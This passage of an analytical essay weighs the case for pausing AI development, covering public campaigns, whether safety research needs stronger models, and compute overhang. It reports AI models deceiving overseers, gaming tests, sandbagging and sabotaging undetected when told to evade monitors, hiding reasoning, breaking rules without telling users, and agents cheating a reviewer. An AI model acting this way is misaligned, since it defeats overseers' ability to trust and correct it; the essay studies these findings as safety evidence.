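Violence, though, can reduce support for a movement. The political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in the United States in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, who promised law and order. Peaceful protests earlier in the decade had won white voters to the Democrats. The AI safety movement could face the same problem. In 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over an attack outside OpenAI's headquarters. Transformer reported that officers found a manifesto in his backpack listing AI executives' names and home addresses, and that he had written online about the risk of extinction. More attacks would make it easier for opponents to associate peaceful campaigners with violence.

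In an experiment, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested how a radical group's demands and tactics each affect support for moderates. They told 2,772 people about invented animal rights and climate groups. When one group used radical tactics, people became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, but a radical agenda alone had no such effect. If that holds for AI, asking for a ban probably doesn't help or harm requests for a slower pace very much.

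Legislators may react differently from the public because they have to choose between actual bills. In California, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed might have made the narrower one he later signed seem like an easy compromise, but he might have signed the narrower one even if he had seen it first.

### Is it dangerous to involve the public?

Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and she wants the public to hear about the costs of letting development continue unchecked. She has also taken opposing arguments seriously, and in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* she discussed reasons to doubt that superhuman AI would pursue goals of its own, or that any such goals would be bad for people.

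In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (November 2026) writes that she thinks getting the public involved is not very dangerous. Some people around her disagree, and see the public as a "wild and crazy god" that campaigners might wake, with wildly unpredictable results. She also thinks the stakes of too much regulation are tiny compared with those of too little. She expects that misguided rules will very often just slow AI down by accident, which she counts as the same kind of mistake as too much regulation.

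In the worked example, her view would make the bad rule less likely and less harmful. A clumsy law that slowed AI by accident might even count as a good rule, because it would give researchers and governments more time. If most mistakes are like that, a campaigner has little reason to worry about whether warning policymakers will help or hurt.

Opponents worry about what an angry public might do. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* describes how public statements could promote enmity, which leads to conflict and then catastrophe. For instance, hostile governments would find it harder to agree on a coordinated pause, and companies that expect only attacks from campaigners may stop sharing what they know. The essay acknowledges that it is hard to judge how much enmity a statement causes, or whether the benefits of open discussion outweigh it. It recommends looking for ways to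 get those benefits without the hostility.

The history of public campaigns fits Grace's view better than the image of a wild god. Even the huge nuclear freeze movement failed to win a freeze, and in 2026 polling very few Americans wanted AI stopped completely. However, Reagan used the same fear of nuclear war to promote missile defence, which the freeze campaigners did not want, and Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors shows that a popular precaution can lead to deaths.

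Campaigners cannot keep the public out of the debate. In November 2026, voters passed dozens of local measures against data centres, mostly without help from people who study AI risk. Campaigners can still influence what the public asks for.

The weak point in Grace's case is her claim about slowing down AI. Nora Belrose and other critics of a pause think that a badly designed slowdown could make AI more dangerous, for example by leaving less careful developers in front. If they are right, some rules that slow AI by accident would count as bad rules. This disagreement is about how AI development works, so evidence about the public can't resolve it.

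### Are the probabilities too small to act on?

Philosophers commonly object to arguments that multiply a tiny chance by an enormous prize. In a story by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him many times over. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. If the case for warning officials has the same structure, we should distrust it.

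The people who give the warnings think catastrophe is more than a remote possibility. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover perhaps as high as 50% without significant extra precautions, and Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute were more sceptical. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, was 0.38%, or roughly 1 in 260, which is still a risk few people would accept for a flight.

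The range of estimates is a problem because nobody can test them against past cases. Breakthrough Journal asks people to examine the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind figures that only look precise. But the estimates could be too low as well as too high, so doubting them is not a reason to treat the danger as negligible.

The chance that any one campaign makes the difference is small. In the 18th century the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because that was about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, and such men don't worry about it. The campaign in the worked example would barely reach that threshold, and a single email to a legislator would fall far below it.

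Buffon's rule gives strange results when each person applies it separately. An average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, according to an estimate by the statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues. If everyone had ignored a chance that small, nobody would have voted. Sending one of ten thousand letters is more like voting than like paying the mugger, because the letters together have a reasonable chance of being noticed. The objection is stronger against a campaign that could succeed only through a long series of unlikely events.

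### Could the same effort do more elsewhere?

A campaign can do some good and still be a poor choice if the same money or time would do more elsewhere. If $10 million spent on safety research would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 5,000, it would do twice as much as the campaign in the worked example. Nobody has reliable numbers for this comparison. It matters more for skilled alignment researchers, because an hour spent on a television interview is an hour away from research that few others can do. Most citizens don't face that choice. 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on AI risk full time if they can, and recommends that everyone else start by telling friends, family and colleagues about their concerns.

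Some advocates would keep campaigning but change the message. Trippenbach and colleagues would put the same effort into talking about jobs and children. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes a similar case from the Social Change Lab trial, whose participants were all British adults. The change described in the title is modest, since a speaker can begin with a nearer danger and mention extinction later. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent support for the other common complaint about extinction warnings, that they distract people from present harms.

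Others think the missing work is planning. In March 2024, robo (2024), a user of the forum LessWrong, argued in *robo's Shortform* that people worried about AI had spent the previous decade researching how to build it safely and neglected to ask governments to make dangerous AI illegal. In robo's view, these people were unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly receptive to regulation. robo expected a moment when 40% of people would realise that AI could take over, and complained that almost nobody was writing about what governments should do then.

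Much of that gap had closed by 2026, when groups such as the AI Futures Project published detailed proposals. But robo's point still affects how to divide the effort. After the July break-ins, senators were drafting legislation within about two months, which left little time to work out from scratch what a good law would say. If a workable draft already exists when officials suddenly want a rule, they are more likely to adopt a good one instead of a bad one.

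## Would safety research make good use of a pause?

Supporters of a pause mainly want time. AI companies improve their models faster than researchers learn to control and test them, and faster than governments set up bodies to oversee them. If the companies stopped for a while, safety work might catch up. Critics doubt it, because researchers learn how to make AI safe largely by working on the newest models.

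### What the time would buy

Some safety work isn't getting done because there are too few people to do it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that exciting research directions in alignment far outnumber the researchers available to pursue them. The shortage matters more now that AI models help to build their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of how alignment research can keep up.

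Institutions need time too. The auditors required by the White House accord, for instance, had no agreed standards to apply when the companies signed it. Writing standards and training auditors don't require a stronger AI model, and auditors have more to learn with each new model.

A pause can help even if safety researchers work more slowly during it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they complete 10 units of useful work a year and that the next generation of models is one year away. Without a pause, developers will have 10 more units to use when they build that generation. A two-year pause would delay it until three years from now. Developers would then have 20 more units if research ran at half speed during the pause, or 12 if it ran at a tenth of full speed. A two-year pause might not be worthwhile at the slower rate, and the rate of research also affects how long a pause is worthwhile.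 But considering research alone, a pause backfires only if it leaves developers with less safety work to use than they would have had without it.

### Belrose's objection

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make alignment research worse. Nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so programmers fix software after watching it fail. Alignment researchers likewise have to observe a model's behavior, correct it and check the result. Belrose called this a feedback loop and thought a pause would break it, because researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models.

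She thought researchers had little left to learn from those models, since she found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being much better aligned than it already was. Users could still trick it into giving harmful answers, but she didn't count that as an alignment failure, because people can trick a well-meaning human assistant too.

Belrose also thought the field's history supported her view. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few small experiments. She judged that this work achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. During a pause, she expected researchers to accept plausible mistakes because they would have no way to test them, so they could make less progress than they would have without a pause.

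Finally, she doubted that governments could stop research that improves AI while allowing safety research to continue. Training models on human ratings of their answers made them better behaved and more useful. If most alignment methods do both, a ban on improving AI would cover many of them.

### Was GPT-4 already well aligned?

Later experiments count against this premise. In November 2023 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 trade shares on behalf of an invented company. Under pressure to make money, the model traded on an illegal insider tip and usually hid the reason from its manager, though nobody had told it to do either.

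In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers found the effect by accident.

Neither experiment shows that GPT-4 was dangerous, since the first was staged and the second involved deliberately bad training. But researchers learnt something about alignment from both, and they could have learnt it during a pause. The models that already existed in 2023 were more useful for alignment research than Belrose thought.

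The rest of her argument looks better in hindsight. GPT-4 was too weak to carry out anything like the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If developers had paused in 2023, researchers could only have guessed at how such an attack would happen.

A pause today would leave researchers with much stronger models to study. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so researchers no longer have to imagine a model with dangerous abilities. Belrose's objection applies to a pause now only if later models would fail in ways that Astra does not.

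### Did research before GPT-3 achieve little?

Training on human ratings, which Belrose counts among alignment's successes, is older than GPT-3. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of the robot and chose the better one, and about 900 choices were enough. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train language models to follow instructions.

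So a small experiment on a weak system can produce a method that works on much stronger ones, though researchers still needed the stronger models to find out how well it worked on them. Belrose has a better case against the theoretical work, since Yudkowsky's institute, which led much of it, has acknowledged failure.

Those years are also a poor guide to what would happen in a pause. Very few people worked on alignment then, and they had no capable language models to study. Researchers in a pause would have today's models and far more colleagues. They might also have many more chips if there were a rule for sharing out computing power like the AI Futures Project's.

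### Better behaviour that is harder to check

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is a good example of Belrose's feedback loop. After the attack, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would attack targets without permission. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

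This does not prove that OpenAI needed a stronger model to fix the problem, because Astra differed from Sol in both its abilities and its alignment training. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of its samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that this limits what its alignment tests can show.

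The summer 2026 system cards describe models that mostly behave better than their predecessors but give researchers new reasons to doubt the tests.

| Model, 2026 | Published by | Better behaviour | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, June | Anthropic | Better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures | Mentions being in a test much more often than earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Anthropic | More aligned than other developers' models | Often recognises tests, and does not always write this down |
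| Claude Opus 5, July | Anthropic | Best score so far on the company's automated audit | Reasoning is less legible than in Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI | About half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated tasks | Less likely to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning |

Before answering, these models write out working notes, known as a chain of thought. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that reading these notes was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Forkast reports that monitors that look only at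 a model's actions work better on Astra than on Sol.

Future models may be even harder to read. Astra uses looped transformers, a design that runs information through the same layers of the network several times, so more of the reasoning can happen without appearing as text. The experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design.

Belrose's argument assumes that newer models give researchers better feedback. If companies adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning, newer models could give worse feedback, and researchers would lose the ability to read that reasoning before they had a replacement. A pause would give them time to build one while they can still check its results against readable reasoning. The trend toward less readable reasoning is not uniform, though. During Opus 5's training, Anthropic did not see the drift into dense, unreadable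 notation that it had noticed in Mythos 5.

### What researchers can learn from existing models

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity directly, which is called interpretability. Belrose herself thought AI was much easier to align than a child or an animal because developers can read and change every connection in an artificial network. They can do this as easily with an old model as with a new one.

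Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an experiment on a model Anthropic had already built. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look slightly better than it was.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes a smaller incident. The model's instructions forbade it to fetch web pages with a particular command. It argued in its notes that the rule did not apply, used the command, and did not tell the user. Anthropic then used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. The output suggested that the model was considering how a grader would see its actions, although nobody was grading it, and that it had some internal awareness of being dishonest. Such translations can be wrong, so the output is only a clue to what happened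 inside the model.

Belrose argued that training would almost certainly weaken a secret plan to harm people, because the training process has access to everything in the network. Breaking a rule to fetch a web page is very different from planning to harm people, but the case suggests that training can leave some concealed reasoning in place.

Reading a model's internals takes a lot of work. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrived at its answers. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours. Researchers could make progress on this kind of research for years without a stronger model.

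A pause could also allow some new experiments. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, proposes that regulators approve particular training runs, so that researchers can learn from bigger systems if they can assure those systems' safety. But the most informative experiments may be the ones whose safety nobody can assure in advance. Belrose also expected government approval to slow safety research, as drug regulation slows medical research. Exemptions would therefore preserve some of the research a pause would otherwise stop, but probably not the research she cared about most.

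### Can AI do the research?

If AI systems can do alignment research themselves, safety work depends less on the number of human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on ten known failures, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and following malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train it out of a small model.

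An agent read the literature, proposed a method and wrote it up. Another AI checked the code, and the agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents could see each other's scores and build on each other's work. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

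According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans could not revise theirs after seeing a result. Anthropic's comparison for deception, in which AI closed 85% of the gap and humans closed 20%, also uses the average human proposal rather than the best one, which came much closer.

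Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Automated safety research may therefore become harder to trust as models improve.

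Most of this work could go ahead during a pause. Each training run used less than a millionth of the computing that PauseAI would allow for a model. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. With more chips, a lab could run many more agents of the kind it already has. But a pause would stop it from building better agents, and the study does not show how much better those agents' research would be.

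Another experiment came closer to what companies will need. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to improve the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, while the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The comparison favors Sonnet 5, because it had been working to raise the early version's score on that same audit. The two models were also close in ability, so the result is weak evidence about whether today's AI could align a much stronger successor.

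### How much progress needs stronger models?

Automated research works best on failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no test because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. These failures could become dangerous in a stronger model, and researchers might not find them until they had such a model. This is a narrower version of Belrose's argument, and it does not depend on GPT-4 having been well aligned.

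They also give a reason to want more time. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each run took half an hour. Other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and studying one of them may take many such runs. AI's abilities are easier to measure, so companies may improve them faster than anyone can improve alignment. Existing models can already work long enough to show some of these slow failures.

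Researchers could partly settle the dispute by developing fixes on one generation of frontier models and testing them, unchanged, on the next. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they applied their methods to larger models, but they went only from a very small model to a small one, a much smaller jump than from GPT-4 to Astra. If fixes usually still work after the larger jump, researchers can prepare for stronger models before anyone builds them, and they mostly need time, staff and computing power. If the fixes usually fail, researchers would have to redo much of their work from a pause once it ended.

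## Would AI progress jump when a pause ended?

During a pause on training AI models, engineers could still design better chips and researchers could still find better methods, unless the rules covered that work too. When the pause ended, developers could use several years of these improvements at once. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. If AI then improved much faster than it would have without a pause, people would have less time to notice and correct each model's faults, and the pause might backfire.

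### How an overhang builds up

Belrose made this argument in her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*. She expected governments to leave chip research alone. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years. Another ten years at that rate would multiply it by 16, and twenty years would multiply it by 256.

Some of the gain would come during the pause. Language models give better answers when they can try many ideas, compare them and check their own work, and cheaper chips lower the cost of doing this. Existing models would therefore get somewhat stronger even if nobody trained a new one. The rest of the gain would come only after developers could train again.

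Belrose thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden progress. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can use older, tested models to help align the new one. After a big jump, the new model may be too far ahead for that to work.

In the comments under *AI pause will likely backfire*, she put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1–2%, and worried more that enforcing a global pause would lead to tyranny. Even if an overhang doubled the alignment risk, by her estimate it would add only one or two percentage points. Someone who shares Christiano's much higher estimate has more to fear from a jump, but also more to gain from the extra time a pause would give.

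### Catching up, or carrying on from the same place

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In the catch-up model, developers return to the trend they would have followed anyway, so after a two-year pause they make two years of progress in a much shorter time. In the delay model, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so every later advance arrives two years late and there is no jump. Stein-Perlman expects the truth is somewhere between the two, but does not know where.

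He suggests a thought experiment to tell them apart. Suppose someone in 2018 had trained a model with as much compute as OpenAI later used for GPT-4. If that model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then compute matters most, and developers can catch up as soon as they are allowed to use it. If it would have been much worse, then developers also needed the methods and experience they gained in the years in between.

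After a pause, AI progress would probably not fully catch up to where it would have been without one. Developers learn from each training run, so a very large run goes better if they have recently done one a tenth of the size. New models also bring in revenue and attract investors and staff, which help to build the next model. A pause would interrupt much of this, though less in 2026 than in 2023, because companies now have popular products they could keep selling.

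### A two-year pause in numbers

The size of the jump depends on what keeps growing during the pause. At Belrose's rate, a company that spent the same amount on chips after a two-year pause as before it would get about 1.7 times as much computing power. A more recent estimate, that computing power per dollar grows by about 30% a year, gives the same result.

But companies have been buying more chips as well as better ones. If the computing power of their clusters, the groups of linked chips on which they train models, kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about six times as great after two years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that the value of OpenAI's computing hardware was growing 2.2-fold a year. Since each dollar also buys more computing power each year, this implies that OpenAI's computing power was growing nearly 2.9-fold a year, or about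 eightfold in two years.

Without a pause, training compute might have grown faster still. Epoch AI thought leading companies could increase it fivefold each year for another one or two years, making it 25 times as large after two. Training compute can grow faster than a company's stock of chips while the company devotes a rising share of them to training, but that share can't rise forever. As of late 2026, 25-fold is probably too high an estimate for the next two years.

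| What happens during a two-year pause | Compute available for training afterwards | Equivalent in ordinary growth, at five times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production stops | No more than before | None |
| Chips get cheaper, spending stays the same | 1.7 times | 4 months |
| Clusters grow 2.5 times a year | 6 times | 14 months |
| Clusters grow at OpenAI's recent rate | 8 times | 16 months |
| Developers catch up fully with the old trend | 25 times | 24 months |

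In the middle rows, developers end up with less compute for training than they would have had without a pause, but they get the increase all at once. Even so, a sixfold increase is not unusually large for a new generation of models. By common estimates, OpenAI used around 70 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-3, although it released intermediate models.

If chip production also stopped, developers would resume with the chips they already had, minus any that had failed. They could not quickly make up the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that it takes one or two years to build a large data centre, about two years to upgrade a chip factory significantly, and four or five to build an advanced one. Existing factories could restart sooner.

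AI progress could still jump after a pause that halted chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's AI chips have the power of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. When the pause ended, a company that could afford it might rent or buy more of the existing chips. And if engineers kept designing chips during the halt, the first new ones would be much better than the last ones made before it.

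### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external interrupted a steady trend and rapid growth then brought the technology back to it. He found no good example.

The closest example of such a jump was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record rose very quickly for two years, but progress stopped again before it quite reached the old trend. Few people were spending much money on the record, which may be why they were slow to use jet engines.

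Heninger later looked at the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited warship construction. The American fleet grew very quickly after the treaties lapsed, but he did not trust the data on fleet sizes. The approach of war would also explain the growth without any overhang.

Heninger gives several possible reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, since the coalition that won it still exists and can defend it. A ban also drives away investors and prospective students, who may not come back quickly. Finally, chipmakers would have less reason to improve AI chips if a pause reduced demand for them. He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one.

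This is useful evidence that a jump is not inevitable, but very few technologies have been completely banned and then had the ban fully lifted, so there were few cases in which to look for an overhang. One was alcohol under Prohibition in the United States, but Heninger could not find data on production costs before and after the ban. A reader of the AI Impacts blog also argued that AI may differ from most technologies. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, the reader said, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training models.

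Technologies can spread fast when everything they need is already in place. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which took off quickly because many people already had computers and modems. Nobody had paused the web, so the example is weak evidence about bans, but it shows that unused equipment can make a later advance more abrupt.

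Heninger's point about demand also depends on the type of pause. If companies could not train new models but could still serve customers, they would have good reason to keep buying chips, and many of those chips could later train models. The AI Futures Project's temporary pause, which would use all of a company's computing power to serve customers, might therefore preserve much of the demand that an overhang depends on.

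### What would the extra compute buy?

More compute does not make a model proportionally more capable. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the relationship using a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. The measure is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled about every seven months, while the compute used to develop AI also grew at a steady rate.

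In their model, the length of task depends on training compute and on how efficiently developers use it:

task length ∝ (efficiency of methods × training compute)^0.45

The exponent is estimated from two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. With an exponent of 0.45, doubling the compute makes the tasks a model can complete about 37% longer.

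After the two-year pause, a model with six times the compute could therefore handle tasks about 2.3 times longer than its predecessor could. If the predecessor could handle a one-hour task, the new model could handle one of about two hours and twenty minutes. With the full 25-fold increase, tasks could be 4.3 times longer. Better methods would add to both figures. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods become about 3.5 times more efficient each year. If methods kept improving at that rate and nobody used them until the pause ended, the new model could handle a seven-hour task. Without a pause, models would have reached tasks of about 13 hours by then, but in smaller steps.

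Methods would probably not improve at that rate, because researchers need compute for experiments. In the model, the growth of task length is proportional to the growth of all the compute used in research and training, so progress slows towards a halt if compute stops growing. When Whitfill and colleagues also accounted for the number of researchers, halving the growth of compute slowed progress by 45% instead of 50%. A freeze on all research compute would therefore leave fewer unused methods than a rule that stopped only the largest training runs.

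These estimates rest on little data, and the gains appeared to level off slightly in the largest models. The model also assumes that compute, rather than labour, limits the discovery of new methods, which rules out very rapid progress by AI researchers on a fixed number of chips. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, found that task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, so the steady seven-month trend behind the model no longer holds. Unless compute also started growing much faster, something else must have contributed to the speed-up.

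If AI systems do much of the research after a pause, companies can use chips both to train larger models and to run more copies of the AI systems that look for better methods. The calculation above leaves out the second use, so the jump could be larger.

### Which methods would researchers find during a pause?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers need to discover new methods. Barnett, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, listed 36 advances behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original experiments used. Nine of the advances needed almost none, since many of these nine were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations.

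Barnett then asked which advances researchers could still have made under a strict compute limit. About half had used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and about half had needed no more than eight H100 GPUs. He concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't dramatically slow the discovery of methods.

The result is less worrying for supporters of a pause than it sounds. Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to check that a method works in large models. Among the advances that did need significant compute, the amount needed also grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year, so a fixed limit would block more of them over time. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably learn to use it more carefully.

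Half of the advances may also account for much less than half of the progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much compute individual methods save. The transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, matched earlier designs with a twentieth to a fiftieth of the compute, but it shows its full advantage only in large models. An improved way of encoding word order, which works in models of any size, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7.

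They also trained small language models of two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One method that they expected to help only in large models, called sparse attention, made training about half as efficient in the smaller model but only slightly less efficient in the larger one. A combination of three methods that they expected to work at any size made training 3.5 times as efficient in the smaller model, but only 1.8 times as efficient in the larger one. A test on a small model can therefore understate or overstate how much a method would help a larger one. Both models were tiny by modern standards, so the experiment can't show how these methods would affect today's largest models.

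*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, discusses a larger estimate of the same effect from a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. That paper estimates that new methods made training 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, given the compute developers were using by the end of that period. If compute had stayed at a low fixed level, the same methods would have made training only 155 times more efficient, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

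Methods would become about 3.6 times more efficient during a two-year pause at the slower rate, and almost 11 times at the faster rate. Even the slower rate may be too high, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from switching to the transformer, and nobody can count on another discovery like that.

Forethought points out that a method which cuts the compute needed by a factor of three today might cut it by a factor of 100 when developers apply it with much more compute. This makes a limit on training runs more effective while it lasts, but it could make the effects of ending the pause harder to predict, because researchers working under the limit could find such a method without knowing how valuable it was. After the pause, developers would need some time to test it in larger models, which would spread out the jump, but safety researchers would have had no chance to prepare for the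 results.

The evidence on these effects comes mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Much recent progress has come from later training stages, such as rewarding a model for solving problems correctly. Forethought suspects that these later methods also work better with more compute, but says the evidence is inconclusive.

### Is rapid catch-up more dangerous than steady progress?

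If AI progress speeds up after a pause, safety researchers gain time before the jump but lose time during it, and the time they lose may be worth more. Like supporters of a surgical pause, Stein-Perlman thinks safety research is most valuable when AI is close to becoming very dangerous. A pause that added two years now but took one year from that later period could therefore be a bad trade.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which faster progress after a pause can make people safer. In the model, one kind of danger grows with the time that a risky AI system exists, for instance because someone might steal it, and another comes from each advance to a more powerful system. During a pause, people remain exposed to the existing system. Afterwards, the developer has more compute and moves through the later stages faster, so people spend less time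 exposed to the later systems.

If researchers learn nothing during a pause, its effect on total risk depends on when it starts. An early pause lowers the total risk because it avoids more exposure later than it adds at first. The two effects are equal if the pause starts 12.8 months into the modelled period, and a pause that starts later raises the risk. The outcome would be better if researchers made useful progress during the pause.

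The result for early pauses relies on the assumption that going twice as fast exactly doubles the danger per month. Each stage then takes half as long, so the total danger of getting through it stays the same. Belrose's argument about feedback loops counts against this assumption. If going twice as fast more than doubles the danger per month, the jump after a pause makes AI more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges this and cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that chips left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress once the agreement ended.

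A growing stock of chips can also make an agreement less stable. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the time a developer needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 5.7 months after both sides have kept to it for two years. The figure is nearly the same, 5.8 months, in a version where AI takes twice as long to develop at full speed. These numbers depend on rates the researchers chose, but the direction makes sense, because a larger stock of chips leaves others less time to respond if someone breaks the agreement.

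### Can governments prevent a jump?

Governments could lift a pause by gradually raising the limit on training compute. Belrose thought this would only partly solve the problem, because the compute developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause.

That is true only if governments try to close the gap quickly. Suppose that clusters become six times as powerful during a two-year pause and then keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. The limit would have to rise about sixfold a year for developers to be using all of that power within two years, which is faster than training compute grew before the pause. If the limit rose fivefold a year, developers would be using all of it in a little over two and a half years, and progress would be no faster than before the pause, at least as far as it depends on compute.

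A slow schedule works only while governments keep to it. According to Stein-Perlman, a limit might disappear suddenly if the law expired, a court struck it down, or a government abandoned it after a rival's breakthrough. If the limit rose only as fast as the clusters grew, some computing power would always be unused, and the danger of its sudden release would remain.

One of Belrose's critics agreed in the comments under *AI pause will likely backfire* that pausing and then removing all limits would make rapid progress more likely, but objected that nobody was proposing this. The critic wanted a pause to lead into permanent international regulation. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't guarantee that the regulation will follow. Both points are fair, and they suggest that advocates should ask for the rules that would replace a pause along with the pause itself.

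Limiting the production of AI chips deals with the cause more directly, because fewer unused chips can build up. But companies also need chips to serve their customers, so this would restrict ordinary use of AI too, unless factories could make chips that run models but cannot train them. Governments could track chips more easily than they could stop their production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a system that combines chip tracing, technical limits and regulators to prevent training runs above an agreed size. An overhang could still grow under such a system, but governments would know how large it was, which would help them raise the limit gradually.

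Regulators could also keep approving some training runs during the pause, as PauseAI suggests. AI Impacts recommends safety audits of models, or a limit that rises gradually, over a fixed limit that is later lifted. Developers would then use some of the new computing power as it became available, and safety researchers could study a series of models, each slightly stronger than the last. Approving more runs would shrink the overhang, but the pause would then provide less extra time.

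### Which pauses carry the most risk?

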